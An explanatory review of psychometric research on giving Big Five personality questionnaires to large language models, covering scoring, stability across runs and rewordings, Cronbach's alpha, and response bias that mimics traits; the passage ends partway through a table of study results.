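# Reliability and validity of personality questionnaire scores in large language models

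## Personality questionnaires and how they are given to chat models

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements that people rate as descriptions of themselves, usually on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Psychologists combine the ratings into scores for a few traits, which they use to compare people and predict their behavior. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models can complete the questionnaires and get trait scores, but researchers disagree about what those scores mean. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of bias in the fictional people that models invent, finds enough support in earlier work to call such tests of models valid and reliable. It also lists three groups (Dorner, Gupta, Zou and their colleagues) who argue against using self-report,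 or answers to questionnaires about oneself, on models at all.

### The Big Five and the two usual questionnaires

Many of these studies measure the Big Five, the five broad traits most used in personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists identified these traits by starting from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that ordinary language has words for the differences between people that matter in daily life. *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John and Srivastava, 1999) traces the work back to Allport and Odbert, who in 1936 collected almost 18,000 terms for telling people apart from an unabridged English dictionary. In the 1940s Cattell reduced 4,500 of the trait words to 35 variables. In 1961 Tupes and Christal reanalysed ratings from eight samples of people using factor analysis, which groups descriptions that tend to vary together,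 and found five clusters and little else. Goldberg found the same five in 1990 from a much longer list of 1,710 adjectives, which partly answered the suspicion that Cattell's short list had produced them.

Extraversion covers sociability, energy and assertiveness. Agreeableness contrasts trust, modesty and concern for others with antagonism. Conscientiousness is the impulse control that lets someone plan, follow rules and finish tasks. Neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety, sadness and tension, the opposite of emotional stability. Openness describes how broad, original and complex a person's mental life is. John and Srivastava compare these very broad categories to "plant" and "animal" in biology, which are useful for a rough first sorting but less useful for predicting what a particular organism will do.

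Studies of language models often use two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the IPIP-NEO. The BFI has 44 items, or statements to rate, with eight to ten for each trait. Each item completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who", and a person needs about five minutes to answer them all. The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, sixty for each trait. Goldberg built it from the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection that now holds over 3,000 items, according to the IPIP website. It divides each trait into six narrower facets of ten items each. The facets of extraversion, for example, include friendliness, gregariousness and assertiveness. Goldberg meant it as a free substitute for the NEO PI-R, a commercial questionnaire. In *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, Johnson (2014) reports an average correlation of 0.73 between the matching scales of the two,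 or 0.94 after correcting for measurement error. Johnson also shortened the IPIP-NEO to 120 items.

The IPIP-NEO is free to copy, so its items are convenient to paste into a prompt. For the same reason, the items and their scoring rules were likely in the models' training data.

### Scoring four items by hand

Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. The scorer therefore reverses the ratings of reverse-keyed items before adding them in. On a five-point scale, this means subtracting the rating from 6, so 5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2, and 3 stays the same. Here are four invented items for extraversion, with one respondent's ratings.

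| Invented item | Key | Rating | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| I strike up conversations in queues | forward | 4 | 4 |
| A full room gives me energy | forward | 5 | 5 |
| I let other people do the talking | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| I would sooner send a message than meet | reverse | 3 | 3 |

The scored values add up to 16. The IPIP instructions use this sum as the score, but most studies of models divide it by the number of items. That gives 4.0 here, on a scale that runs from 1 to 5 however many items there are.

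Suppose the respondent had answered 5 to every item without reading. The two forward-keyed items would score 5 each and the two reverse-keyed items 1 each, for an average of 3.0, the middle of the scale. Four forward-keyed items would have given 5.0, the highest possible extraversion score. Reverse-keyed items therefore guard against response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the answer scale whatever the item says, but they do so fully only when there are as many of them as forward-keyed items. The BFI does not have this balance. Eight of its ten openness items are forward-keyed, so answering 5 to every item gives a score of 4.2 for openness and 3.5 for extraversion. Johnson chose not to balance the keys in the 120-item version because he put internal consistency first, and all four of its anxiety items are forward-keyed.

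### Getting an answer out of a model

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A researcher can therefore obtain a rating either by recording the most probable of the permitted answers, "1" to "5", or by letting the model write a reply and reading the number from it.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) ranked the answer options by probability for 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a validation study later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They could read the probabilities directly for Google's PaLM models. Access to the other models varied widely, so for those they used software that blocks every output except the answer options and picks the most likely one.

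The choice of method affects what a score can show. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.46 and "3" a probability of 0.40, ranking records a 4 every time, just as it would if the probability of "4" were 0.99. The score repeats perfectly but hides how close the two probabilities were. Sampled text would give a 3 almost as often as a 4. Ranking also produces a number even when the model, writing freely, would have replied that it has no personality to rate. Free text is closer to how people use chatbots, but the data are noisier and some replies contain no usable number.

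A person answers the whole questionnaire in one sitting. The official advice for IPIP questionnaires is to scatter each trait's items through the list and to alternate positively and negatively keyed items, so that people attend to each statement and are less likely to notice which ones belong together. A researcher can also give a model the whole list in one conversation, but the model then predicts each rating from text that includes its earlier ratings. Its ratings may therefore fit together because it matched them to its previous answers. Serapio-García and colleagues avoided this by putting each item in a separate prompt, which also prevents item order from influencing the ratings.

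Finally, the researcher decides who the model should answer as. It answers as the assistant its developer trained unless the researcher adds a persona prompt, which is text that tells it to answer or act as a given kind of person. One of the prompts in the 18-model study gives a description that begins "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli. I've never met my father." It then presents the item "I value cooperation over competition" and ends with the request "please rate how accurately this describes you", followed by the numbers 1 to 5 and a label for each.

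Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 such descriptions with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of wording the answer scale, which made 1,250 versions of each item. The BFI, the IPIP-NEO and 11 further tests had 419 items in all, so each model gave 523,750 ratings. They needed this variety because, under ranking, the same prompt always yields the same answer. A model without personas would therefore have only one score for each trait, and correlations cannot be calculated from a single score. Their analysis treats each of the 1,250 combinations as a respondent, that is, as one test-taker.

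A strong correlation across those 1,250 respondents means that a model told to be a certain person stays in character from one test to the next. Some of the descriptions make that easy because they state a trait outright ("I'm usually very shy"). Such data were not designed to show whether the model has a character of its own when nobody has assigned one, or whether it differs in any lasting way from another company's model.

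### Reliability, validity and the ceiling on prediction

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is systematic and not random error. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* starts from the assumption that every observed score x is the sum of a true score t and an error e, where the error averages out to zero and has nothing to do with the true score. The variances then simply add:

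σ²(x) = σ²(t) + σ²(e)

and reliability is the part that belongs to the true scores:

r_xx = σ²(t) / σ²(x)

If the variance of scores across respondents is 0.50, and 0.10 of that is noise, reliability is 0.80. Researchers can't observe t directly, so they have to estimate reliability. They may repeat the measurement and look at stability, the agreement of a respondent's scores across repeated runs, rewordings and conversations. Or they may use a single administration to look at internal consistency, which is how strongly the items of one scale correlate with each other, usually summarised by Cronbach's alpha.

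The term "true score" is misleading. It means the average score a respondent would get over endless repetitions, and that average can be wrong. If a bathroom scale is set 4 kg too high and a woman who weighs 60 kg steps on it ten times, it shows 64 kg each time. Averaging the readings doesn't correct them, because repetition averages out random error but not systematic error.

A bathroom scale with a constant error still ranks a family by weight and correctly shows a loss of 2 kg. It fails only when someone needs the actual weight, for example to work out a dose of medicine. A scale whose display was wired to a height sensor would have a worse fault. Its readings would be just as repeatable, and across many people they would even correlate with weight, since taller people tend to be heavier, but they would not change when someone lost weight. A model's agreeableness score could be repeatable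 in the same way, because training has fixed how the model describes itself, regardless of how it responds to a rude user.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score. A miscalibrated weighing scale can support "she is heavier than her sister" but not "she weighs 64 kg", so it can only be called valid or invalid for a particular interpretation or use. Psychologists collect several kinds of evidence. A questionnaire scale has convergent validity if it relates strongly to other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it relates only weakly to measures of different traits. It has criterion validity if it relates as expected to an outcome outside the questionnaire, such as observed behaviour.

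Reliability and criterion validity are connected by an inequality:

|r_xy| ≤ √(r_xx · r_yy)

Here r_xy is the correlation between the questionnaire score x and the outcome y, and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities. The correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Charles Spearman published a formula in 1904 in which the observed correlation equals the correlation between the two sets of true scores multiplied by that square root. The limit follows because the correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1.

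Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, and behaviour is measured with a single short task that has a reliability of 0.40. The largest correlation a researcher could find between the two is √(0.90 × 0.40), or 0.60, so an observed correlation of 0.30 would be half the maximum. A perfectly reliable questionnaire would raise the maximum only to 0.63, while observing the behaviour more often, until its reliability reached 0.80, would raise it to 0.85. A weak correlation may therefore reflect a poor measurement of behaviour as much as a poor questionnaire.

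The inequality gives only an upper limit on the correlation. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.90 can correlate at 0.90, at 0.10 or not at all, and improving reliability will not create a correlation between unrelated true scores. This limit also assumes that the errors in x and y are independent. If a stray phrase in the prompt shifts both the ratings and the behaviour in the same direction, as it might when both come from one conversation, the observed correlation can be too high.

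### From answers to trait to behaviour

Readers of a personality score may infer a trait from the answers, and then behaviour from the trait. *AI Psychometrics*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes both inferences. According to the article, models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the writings of countless people, questionnaires can reveal those traits, and the traits can influence what the models produce in use.

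In the research that John and Srivastava summarise, people think of a trait as stable, long-lasting and internally caused, and they need to see it more often and in more kinds of situation than a passing mood before they attribute it to anyone. To infer such a trait from a model's answers, researchers have to rule out that the answers came from the wording, a habit of agreeing or the persona in the prompt, and they need evidence from outside the questionnaire to link the trait to behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues concede that a model's reliable answers about agreeableness may not reflect a tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks.

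How much of this chain is needed depends on how the scores are used. Comparing models requires at least the step to a trait. In *Humanizing LLMs*, a survey of the field, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compiled a "Psychological ID" for each of six model families, in which the GPT models score high in conscientiousness and agreeableness and Meta's Llama models score lower in both. Safety assessment requires the whole chain, because a low agreeableness score matters for safety only if it predicts hostile or manipulative behavior. Serapio-García and colleagues give safety as one of their motives, citing chatbots that had shown undesirable personalities in public.

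Models that stand in for human survey respondents may not need to have the traits being measured. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) evaluates such stand-ins by questionnaire. Matching answers are enough if the aim is only to reproduce how a population fills in a form, but not if the simulated people are also supposed to buy, vote or quarrel. Developers who want to set a chatbot's personality also need more than matching answers. *FATE-5* (2026), which trains models to express chosen levels of the Big Five, uses one set of questionnaires for training and another for evaluation, and also assesses dialogue.

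For people, decades of evidence support both steps. John and Srivastava report that BFI scores from the same people three months apart correlate at 0.85 on average, and that the scores agree substantially with ratings by peers who have observed the person's behavior. They also report links to life outcomes. Adolescents low in agreeableness and conscientiousness are more likely to become delinquent, conscientiousness predicts job performance in general, and extraversion predicts success in sales and management.

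Even so, the link between questionnaire scores and behaviour is moderate, and its strength depends on the behaviour. Johnson recalls a 1972 study in which Goldberg compared ways of building questionnaires. Scales built by two of the common methods correlated at around 0.40 with the most predictable outcomes and around 0.10 with the least predictable. Other people's judgements of a student's sociability were far easier to predict than the student's choice of subject.

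All of this evidence concerns human beings, and it is convincing partly because the person who fills in the form is the same person whom colleagues rate and who later does the job. With a model, the researcher has to define what counts as the same respondent. It could be the trained model under every prompt, the model with one persona, or a single conversation. Evidence gathered for one of these does not automatically hold for the others.

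## Stability across repeated runs, rewordings and conversations

A model's score can be stable across repeated runs of the same prompt, across changes to the wording of items or the order of answer options, and when other conversation precedes the questionnaire. A model can have one of these kinds of stability without the others. Much of the disagreement about whether models give stable scores comes from studies that tested different kinds.

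### Identical answers at temperature zero

When a model writes its answers freely, a setting called temperature controls how random its choice of words is. At temperature 1 the model samples from its unadjusted probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable continuation. At temperature 0, as with ranking, the same prompt produces the same rating every time, or nearly so. This repeatability comes from the setting, and it would occur even if the ratings had nothing to do with what the items mean.

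Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire three times at temperature 0. They then varied the item wording across the three runs, and separately the order of the answer options. The table gives the percentage of items that got the same score in all three runs.

| Model | Same prompt | Items reworded | Options reordered | Options reordered, earlier answers kept |
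|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87 | 72 | 12 | 59 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84 | 54 | 45 | 91 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 100 | 58 | 37 | 41 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 100 | 28 | 24 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 55 | 8 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 47 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 93 | 54 | 54 | 67 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave identical answers across repeated runs when the answer options stayed in the same order. When the options were reordered, its answers matched on 8% of the items. Three random picks from five options would all match 4% of the time. Answers from the two OpenAI models varied slightly between runs even when nothing was changed, because OpenAI's service is not fully deterministic.

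### Findings from 2023 and 2024

Most early evidence suggested that scores were unstable. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 psychological questionnaires. Trivial formatting changes altered the answers, and adding one space after a colon stopped one model, Falcon-7B, from giving any valid answers.

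The researchers also reversed the meaning of each statement, so a model that agreed with the original should disagree with the reversed one. Ten of the 15 models in this test scored near or below chance. Reversal is a harder test than reordering the options, because a model that answers "yes" to everything passes the reordering test perfectly but fails every reversal. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 0.6 on all the consistency checks, a threshold the researchers had picked by inspecting the results. Persona prompts did not help, and even "You are a normal person" lowered the average consistency under reversal.

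*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2024) compared prompts that meant the same thing, changed the order of the options, and concluded that the tests are unreliable. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) measured how often single answers to the BFI changed in eight mostly small models. A different instruction changed 37% of the answers, a reworded item 23%, and a reversed list of options 62%. The paper's replacement test, which describes a situation and offers four courses of action, reduced the effect of option order to 34% but not the effect of rewording, which still changed 25% of the answers.

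Huang and colleagues (2024), by contrast, gave models the BFI under thousands of combinations of prompt settings and found the results largely robust, according to Sandhan and colleagues' summary.

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, objected that Huang's group had reported small variations without calculating a retest coefficient, which psychologists use to judge stability over time. Their first version tested only GPT-3. A revised version added six models, each tested twice, five days apart. They used weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For conscientiousness on the BFI-2, a newer 60-item version of the BFI, kappa was 0.97 for Llama 3, 0.94 for GPT-4o and −0.20 for GPT-4.

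These coefficients need careful interpretation. No developer updated a model during the five days between the two dates, so the second test was another run of the same models, whereas people change as they live through the days between two sittings. Kappa also depends on how much the ratings differ within a scale. GPT-3 gave the same rating to every item about public self-consciousness on both days, so the researchers could not compute a coefficient even though its ratings were perfectly stable.

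### PERSIST

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026 and introduced a test framework called PERSIST. The study covers 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters and draws on more than two million ratings. The questionnaires were the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In each run of the basic experiment, a model answered the items one after another in a single conversation at temperature 0. Each model completed 250 runs, each with the items in a random order, and the researchers calculated the standard deviation of each item's ratings across those runs.

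Larger models varied less, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A standard deviation of 0.3 can mean that a model rates an item 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth, or that it nearly always gives a 5 but switches to 1 about once in 180 runs. The standard deviation alone does not distinguish these patterns, though the second would worry a safety assessor far more.

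The runs behind the basic PERSIST result differed only in the order of the items, and order can affect the ratings only because the earlier items and ratings stay in the conversation. The result is therefore about how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones.

The researchers then rewrote items that seemed to fit only humans, to see whether this would steady the ratings. "Is depressed, blue", for example, became "Focuses on negative aspects". Ratings on the adapted questionnaires varied about as much as on the originals, so the human-specific wording cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also wrote 100 rewordings of each item. The four largest models' ratings varied more with rewording than with reordering, but the 19 smaller models showed no clear difference.

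Step-by-step reasoning before the answer made ratings vary more in Qwen, DeepSeek and two Claude models added for this experiment. The ratings of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models also varied more as reasoning effort increased. These runs used temperature 0.6, because reasoning models work poorly at 0. In most of the models where the team could measure it, reasoning also raised the probability that the model gave to its final rating. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the model writes a different justification in each run and that the rating then follows from it.

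The PERSIST researchers conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. Their data do not establish this, because they recorded only questionnaire ratings, as they acknowledge. They also note that large models give more extreme ratings, and a rating near 1 or 5 has less room to vary, so some of the steadiness of large models may be an effect of the rating scale.

### After other conversation

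The last column of the table above comes from runs in which Sandhan and colleagues kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. Agreement usually rose, because the earlier answers serve as examples and the model continues the pattern. To see how strong this effect is, they changed the earlier answers so that the model appeared to have chosen the neutral option every time. The models ordinarily chose that option for two or three of the 120 items. With the falsified answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it for every item.

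So two runs may agree because both continue the same record of earlier answers. The scores also differ from those the model would have given without that history. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo became much more consistent under reordered options when their earlier answers stayed in view, but they also showed the largest shifts in trait scores.

In PERSIST, by contrast, conversation history made models under 50 billion parameters much more variable and made only the four largest more consistent. The results probably differ because of what the history contained. Sandhan and colleagues kept the questions in the same order in every run, so the model had much the same pattern to continue. In PERSIST, Tosato and colleagues changed the wording from run to run, so the history was different each time.

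*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested stability in conversations closer to ordinary talk than a record of questionnaire answers. The researchers told seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1, to act as adults with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and each model talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. On a self-report scale from 0 to 36, average scores changed by no more than 0.2 points between turn 6 and turn 18. Three of the seven models also rated the conversations as outside observers, and their ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom personas and by 2.4 for the moderate ones. On a sample of 20 texts from a related experiment, such ratings had agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

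The persona became less evident in the conversation, but the models' self-reports remained stable. The persona description stays in the prompt throughout, so the self-ratings can match it regardless of what the model has written. Without a persona, the models gave themselves an average of 14.7 in single-turn tests, while observers rated their texts at 2.2.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) could also check accuracy in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, because they based their personas on five published patient cases with known questionnaire scores. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs gave exactly the same rating. Yet the scores from all six models were too high, by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average on a scale from 0 to 6. The error was larger for milder cases. The mildest patient had scored 2.64, but the models' averages for her ranged from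 4.08 to 5.37. Longer conversation raised the scores slightly further in four of the five models tested.

### Steady averages and scattered single runs

Reports of high and low stability can both be right, because a model's average over many items is more stable than its answer to a single item. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models the items of 45 questionnaires at temperature 1, each item in its own prompt. Three items appeared twice in identical prompts. The models gave the same rating both times in 70.5% of cases, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.55. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. When the researchers averaged each model's ratings over those 35 items, separately for each appearance, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.915 across the 50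 models.

If the errors in nine item scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors are not independent when the items share a conversation and an early answer influences later ones. Averaging over separate runs avoids this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports model-level correlations between runs of at least 0.965.

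Scores that are stable on average can still include an occasional run that is far off. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) describes 9,000 persona scores, each from five administrations with the items reshuffled. All five gave the same score in 61% of cases, and the gap between the highest and lowest averaged 0.22 points but reached 2.67. The researchers take the median of the five to limit the effect of outliers. Someone who gives the questionnaire only once can't do this or tell whether the score is an outlier.

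For comparing models, then, averages over many runs can be dependable. They say much less about the single conversation that a user will have.

### Who counts as the respondent

Researchers must decide who the respondents are before they can calculate reliability. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that researchers have not agreed on this. Some treat a model as one individual, some treat it as a population whose answers form a distribution, and others create individuals with persona prompts.

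The choice of respondent can decide the result. Suppose several models each answer an agreeableness scale under many personas, several times per persona. The variances below are invented and add up to 0.80. Each column shows which of them count as real differences for one choice of respondent.

| Source of variance | Variance | Model | Model with a persona | Single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models differ from each other | 0.02 | real | real | real |
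| Personas differ from each other | 0.60 | noise | real | real |
| Models play the same persona differently | 0.08 | noise | real | real |
| The whole score shifts from run to run | 0.06 | noise | noise | real |
| Ratings of single items slip | 0.04 | noise | noise | noise |
| **Reliability of one score** | | **0.025** | **0.875** | **0.95** |

All three columns use the same data. The 0.95 means that the items agree within a run, but the next run might still give a different score. The 0.875 means that different personas get different scores. Neither figure is evidence that one company's model is more agreeable than another's.

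The reliability of 0.025 is for a single run with a randomly chosen persona, and a better design can raise it. If every model answers as the same 50 personas, 20 times each, the differences between personas affect all models equally and drop out of the comparison. The remaining noise is 0.08/50 + 0.10/1,000, or about 0.0017, and reliability rises to 0.02/0.0217, or 0.92. A study of one model without personas has no differences between respondents to detect, so reliability is zero however little the scores vary, and a standard deviation is more useful.

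The two patient studies show the same dependence in real data. In the ADHD experiment with separate conversations, the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and the choice of model for 0.3%. In the eating-disorder experiment, the choice of model accounted for 49% and the patient's case for 14%. The ADHD personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, with average scores of 1.2 and 29.0, so they were bound to account for most of the variance. The eating-disorder cases were all patients, whom the models portrayed as similarly ill, so differences between models made up a larger share of the variance.

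Comparing a model with humans can make it look more reliable than it is. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares simulated survey respondents with a pooled human retest figure of 0.78. Personas written to be sharply different from each other could easily exceed that figure, because retest reliability rises when respondents differ more, and people in an ordinary sample are more alike.

### Whether a model can have traits

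Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to read a model's result on a human test as evidence of a human-like trait. They write that a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and score questionnaire items based on how a sample from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, answers them. The scores are meaningful because they predict how members of that population behave. A language model is not a member of that population, so researchers cannot assume without new evidence that its answers reflect the same trait or that its scores predict its behavior.

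Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality. They want researchers to test whether the items relate to the trait in the same way for models as for people, and they would prefer new tests designed for AI. They also warn against being impressed when a model scores like a human, because random answers on a five-point scale average 3, and average human scores on one Big Five questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66.

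The CHI workshop paper *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on models for each of six characteristics that psychologists use to define a personality trait.

| A personality trait | Their assessment of language models |
|---|---|
| is an internal factor | Mixed. Some answers form coherent patterns, but these may only reproduce the training text. |
| is stable over time | The evidence is thin and contradictory. |
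| is consistent across situations | Little support. Scores shift with prompts, personas and conversation partners. |
| distinguishes individuals | Limited support. Most models share one socially desirable profile. |
| influences behaviour | Mixed. |
| summarises behaviour usefully | No. Items such as "I am the life of the party" do not apply. |

They conclude that models do not fully meet any of the six. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) similarly describes model personality as volatile and dependent on the input, and calls for a separate theory.

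Stability over time means little for a model whose weights stay fixed. The more important question is whether an updated version is still the same respondent. Plisiecki and colleagues found a correlation of 0.915, which shows that models differ from one another in some repeatable way, even if their profiles look alike.

Inconsistency across situations is better documented. Lee and colleagues placed each description of agreeable behaviour in five situations, and in 52% of cases the models' choices split three to two between agreeable and disagreeable. The researchers see this as natural, since people also adapt to context.

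The best reply to both critiques is that a trait does not have to be something inside the respondent. Lee and colleagues follow a view in psychology that treats personality as an enduring pattern of behaviour and language, with no claim about an inner mechanism or cause. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses "stable behavioral tendencies" to mean response patterns that persist across generation settings, and says that these do not imply enduring personality characteristics. Calling a glass fragile means that it breaks when struck, and does not require the glass to be an individual. In the same way, a researcher could say that a certain model, with a certain prompt, tends to give in when users object.

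This addresses the charge of ontological error and makes the first of the six characteristics unnecessary. Most of the others still apply, because a disposition must appear repeatedly and under the conditions that matter. The researcher also has to say whether the disposition belongs to the model or the persona. A repeatable questionnaire score directly establishes only a disposition to give certain ratings.

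## Internal consistency, response bias and social desirability

A model's tendency to give certain ratings can be stable yet unrelated to the trait a scale is named after. For example, a model that favors high numbers today will probably favor them tomorrow. Repeating the questionnaire cannot reveal this problem, so researchers also check internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to a scale's items go together. This check is useful in people but can mislead badly in language models, because items also go together when one answering habit affects all of them.

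### Cronbach's alpha

For a scale of J items whose scored ratings add up to a total X, the formula for Cronbach's alpha is

α = J/(J − 1) × C/σ²(X)

Here σ²(X) is the variance of the total across respondents. C is the sum of the covariances between different items, counting each pair twice, and a covariance measures how far two items rise and fall together. Unrelated items give an alpha of 0 and identical items give 1. When all items have the same variance, alpha depends only on their average correlation r and their number:

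α = J·r / (1 + (J − 1)·r)

Cronbach's alpha depends heavily on the number of items. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81, and sixty items with the same average correlation have an alpha of 0.96. Researchers commonly accept an alpha of 0.7 or more.

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) explain in *Part II* that, when the random errors of different items are independent, alpha equals the reliability of the score only if the true scores of any two items differ by the same constant for every respondent. If they don't, alpha is lower than the reliability, though it is often read as the reliability itself. Their example is a "test" that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. Measuring the same adults again would give almost the same totals, so reliability is close to 1, but the three quantities have little in common, so alpha is close to 0.

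Alpha also depends only on the average covariance, so it cannot show whether a scale measures one thing or two. For example, alpha is 0.72 both for six items that all correlate at 0.3 and for six items that form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0.1 between groups.

Alpha also fails to separate response bias from the trait being measured. In classical test theory, the true score includes anything that repeats across measurements, including a stable tendency to agree. If all the items are forward-keyed, this tendency shifts all their scores in the same direction and raises alpha.

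### A rating as trait plus bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the rating that respondent i gives to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

The midpoint of the answer scale is m, which is 3 on a five-point scale. The respondent's trait level is θ_i, and the key k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b_i is positive if the respondent leans toward the high end of the scale and negative if it leans toward the low end. The last term is noise. The key multiplies the trait level but not the bias, so it is possible to separate the two.

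Take a respondent with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5. Apart from noise, its average rating is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 on the forward-keyed items and 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 on the reverse-keyed ones. In general the forward average F and the reverse average R are

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait enters the two averages with opposite signs and the bias enters both with the same sign. If trait and bias are independent of each other, the covariance of F and R across respondents is therefore

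Cov(F, R) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

The correlation between respondents' forward and reverse averages is negative when they differ mostly in the trait and positive when they differ mostly in bias. With enough items for the noise to average out, the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is that correlation.

The same two averages also give estimates of each respondent's trait and bias. The trait estimate is the midpoint plus (F − R)/2, and the bias estimate is (F + R)/2 minus the midpoint. For the respondent above, these are 4 and 0.5.

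Suppose trait variance is 0.1, bias variance is 0.9, noise variance is 1, and the scale has ten items. If all ten are forward-keyed, each item has a variance of 2 and each pair has a covariance of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. There are 90 pairs (counting both orders), so C is 90, the variance of the total is 20 + 90 = 110, and alpha is 10/9 × 90/110 = 0.91.

If five of the items are reverse-keyed, the scorer flips their ratings, which makes all the items measure the trait in the same direction but reverses the sign of the bias in those five. Two items with the same key still have a covariance of 1, but two items with opposite keys have a covariance of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The 40 pairs with the same key contribute 40 to C and the 50 pairs with opposite keys contribute −40, so C and alpha are both 0.

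| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Alpha | Score variance from trait | Score variance from bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 9% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 19% | 62% |
| 4 | 0.17 | 42% | 15% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The rest of the variance is noise. Alpha falls sharply across the four scales even as the score becomes a better measure of the trait. On the balanced scale, the bias cancels out of the total, so the score's reliability of 0.5 comes entirely from the trait. Alpha underestimates this reliability because the true scores of a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item differ by twice the bias, which varies between respondents. Choosing the scale with the highest alpha would therefore mean choosing the one that measures the trait worst.

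If trait and bias swap variances, so that the trait has 0.9 and the bias 0.1, alpha is again 0.91 with ten forward-keyed items and falls only to 0.89 when five of the ten are reverse-keyed. A test developer who works with people may therefore never notice how much alpha can depend on item keying.

The zero in the last row depends on the number of items. A balanced scale of sixty items with the original variances has an alpha of 0.73, because a small trait variance adds up over many items. A long, balanced questionnaire can therefore have a respectable alpha even when respondents differ nine times as much in bias as in the trait.

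### Fifty-six models and twenty-one thousand people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models and treated each model as one respondent. Forty-six were open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They presented each item in a new conversation and used archived answers from 20,993 people for comparison. The questionnaire is suitable for comparing answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items because each of its five scales has nearly equal numbers of both. Neuroticism, for example, has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items. The table gives the correlation between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages.

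| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models with varied answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

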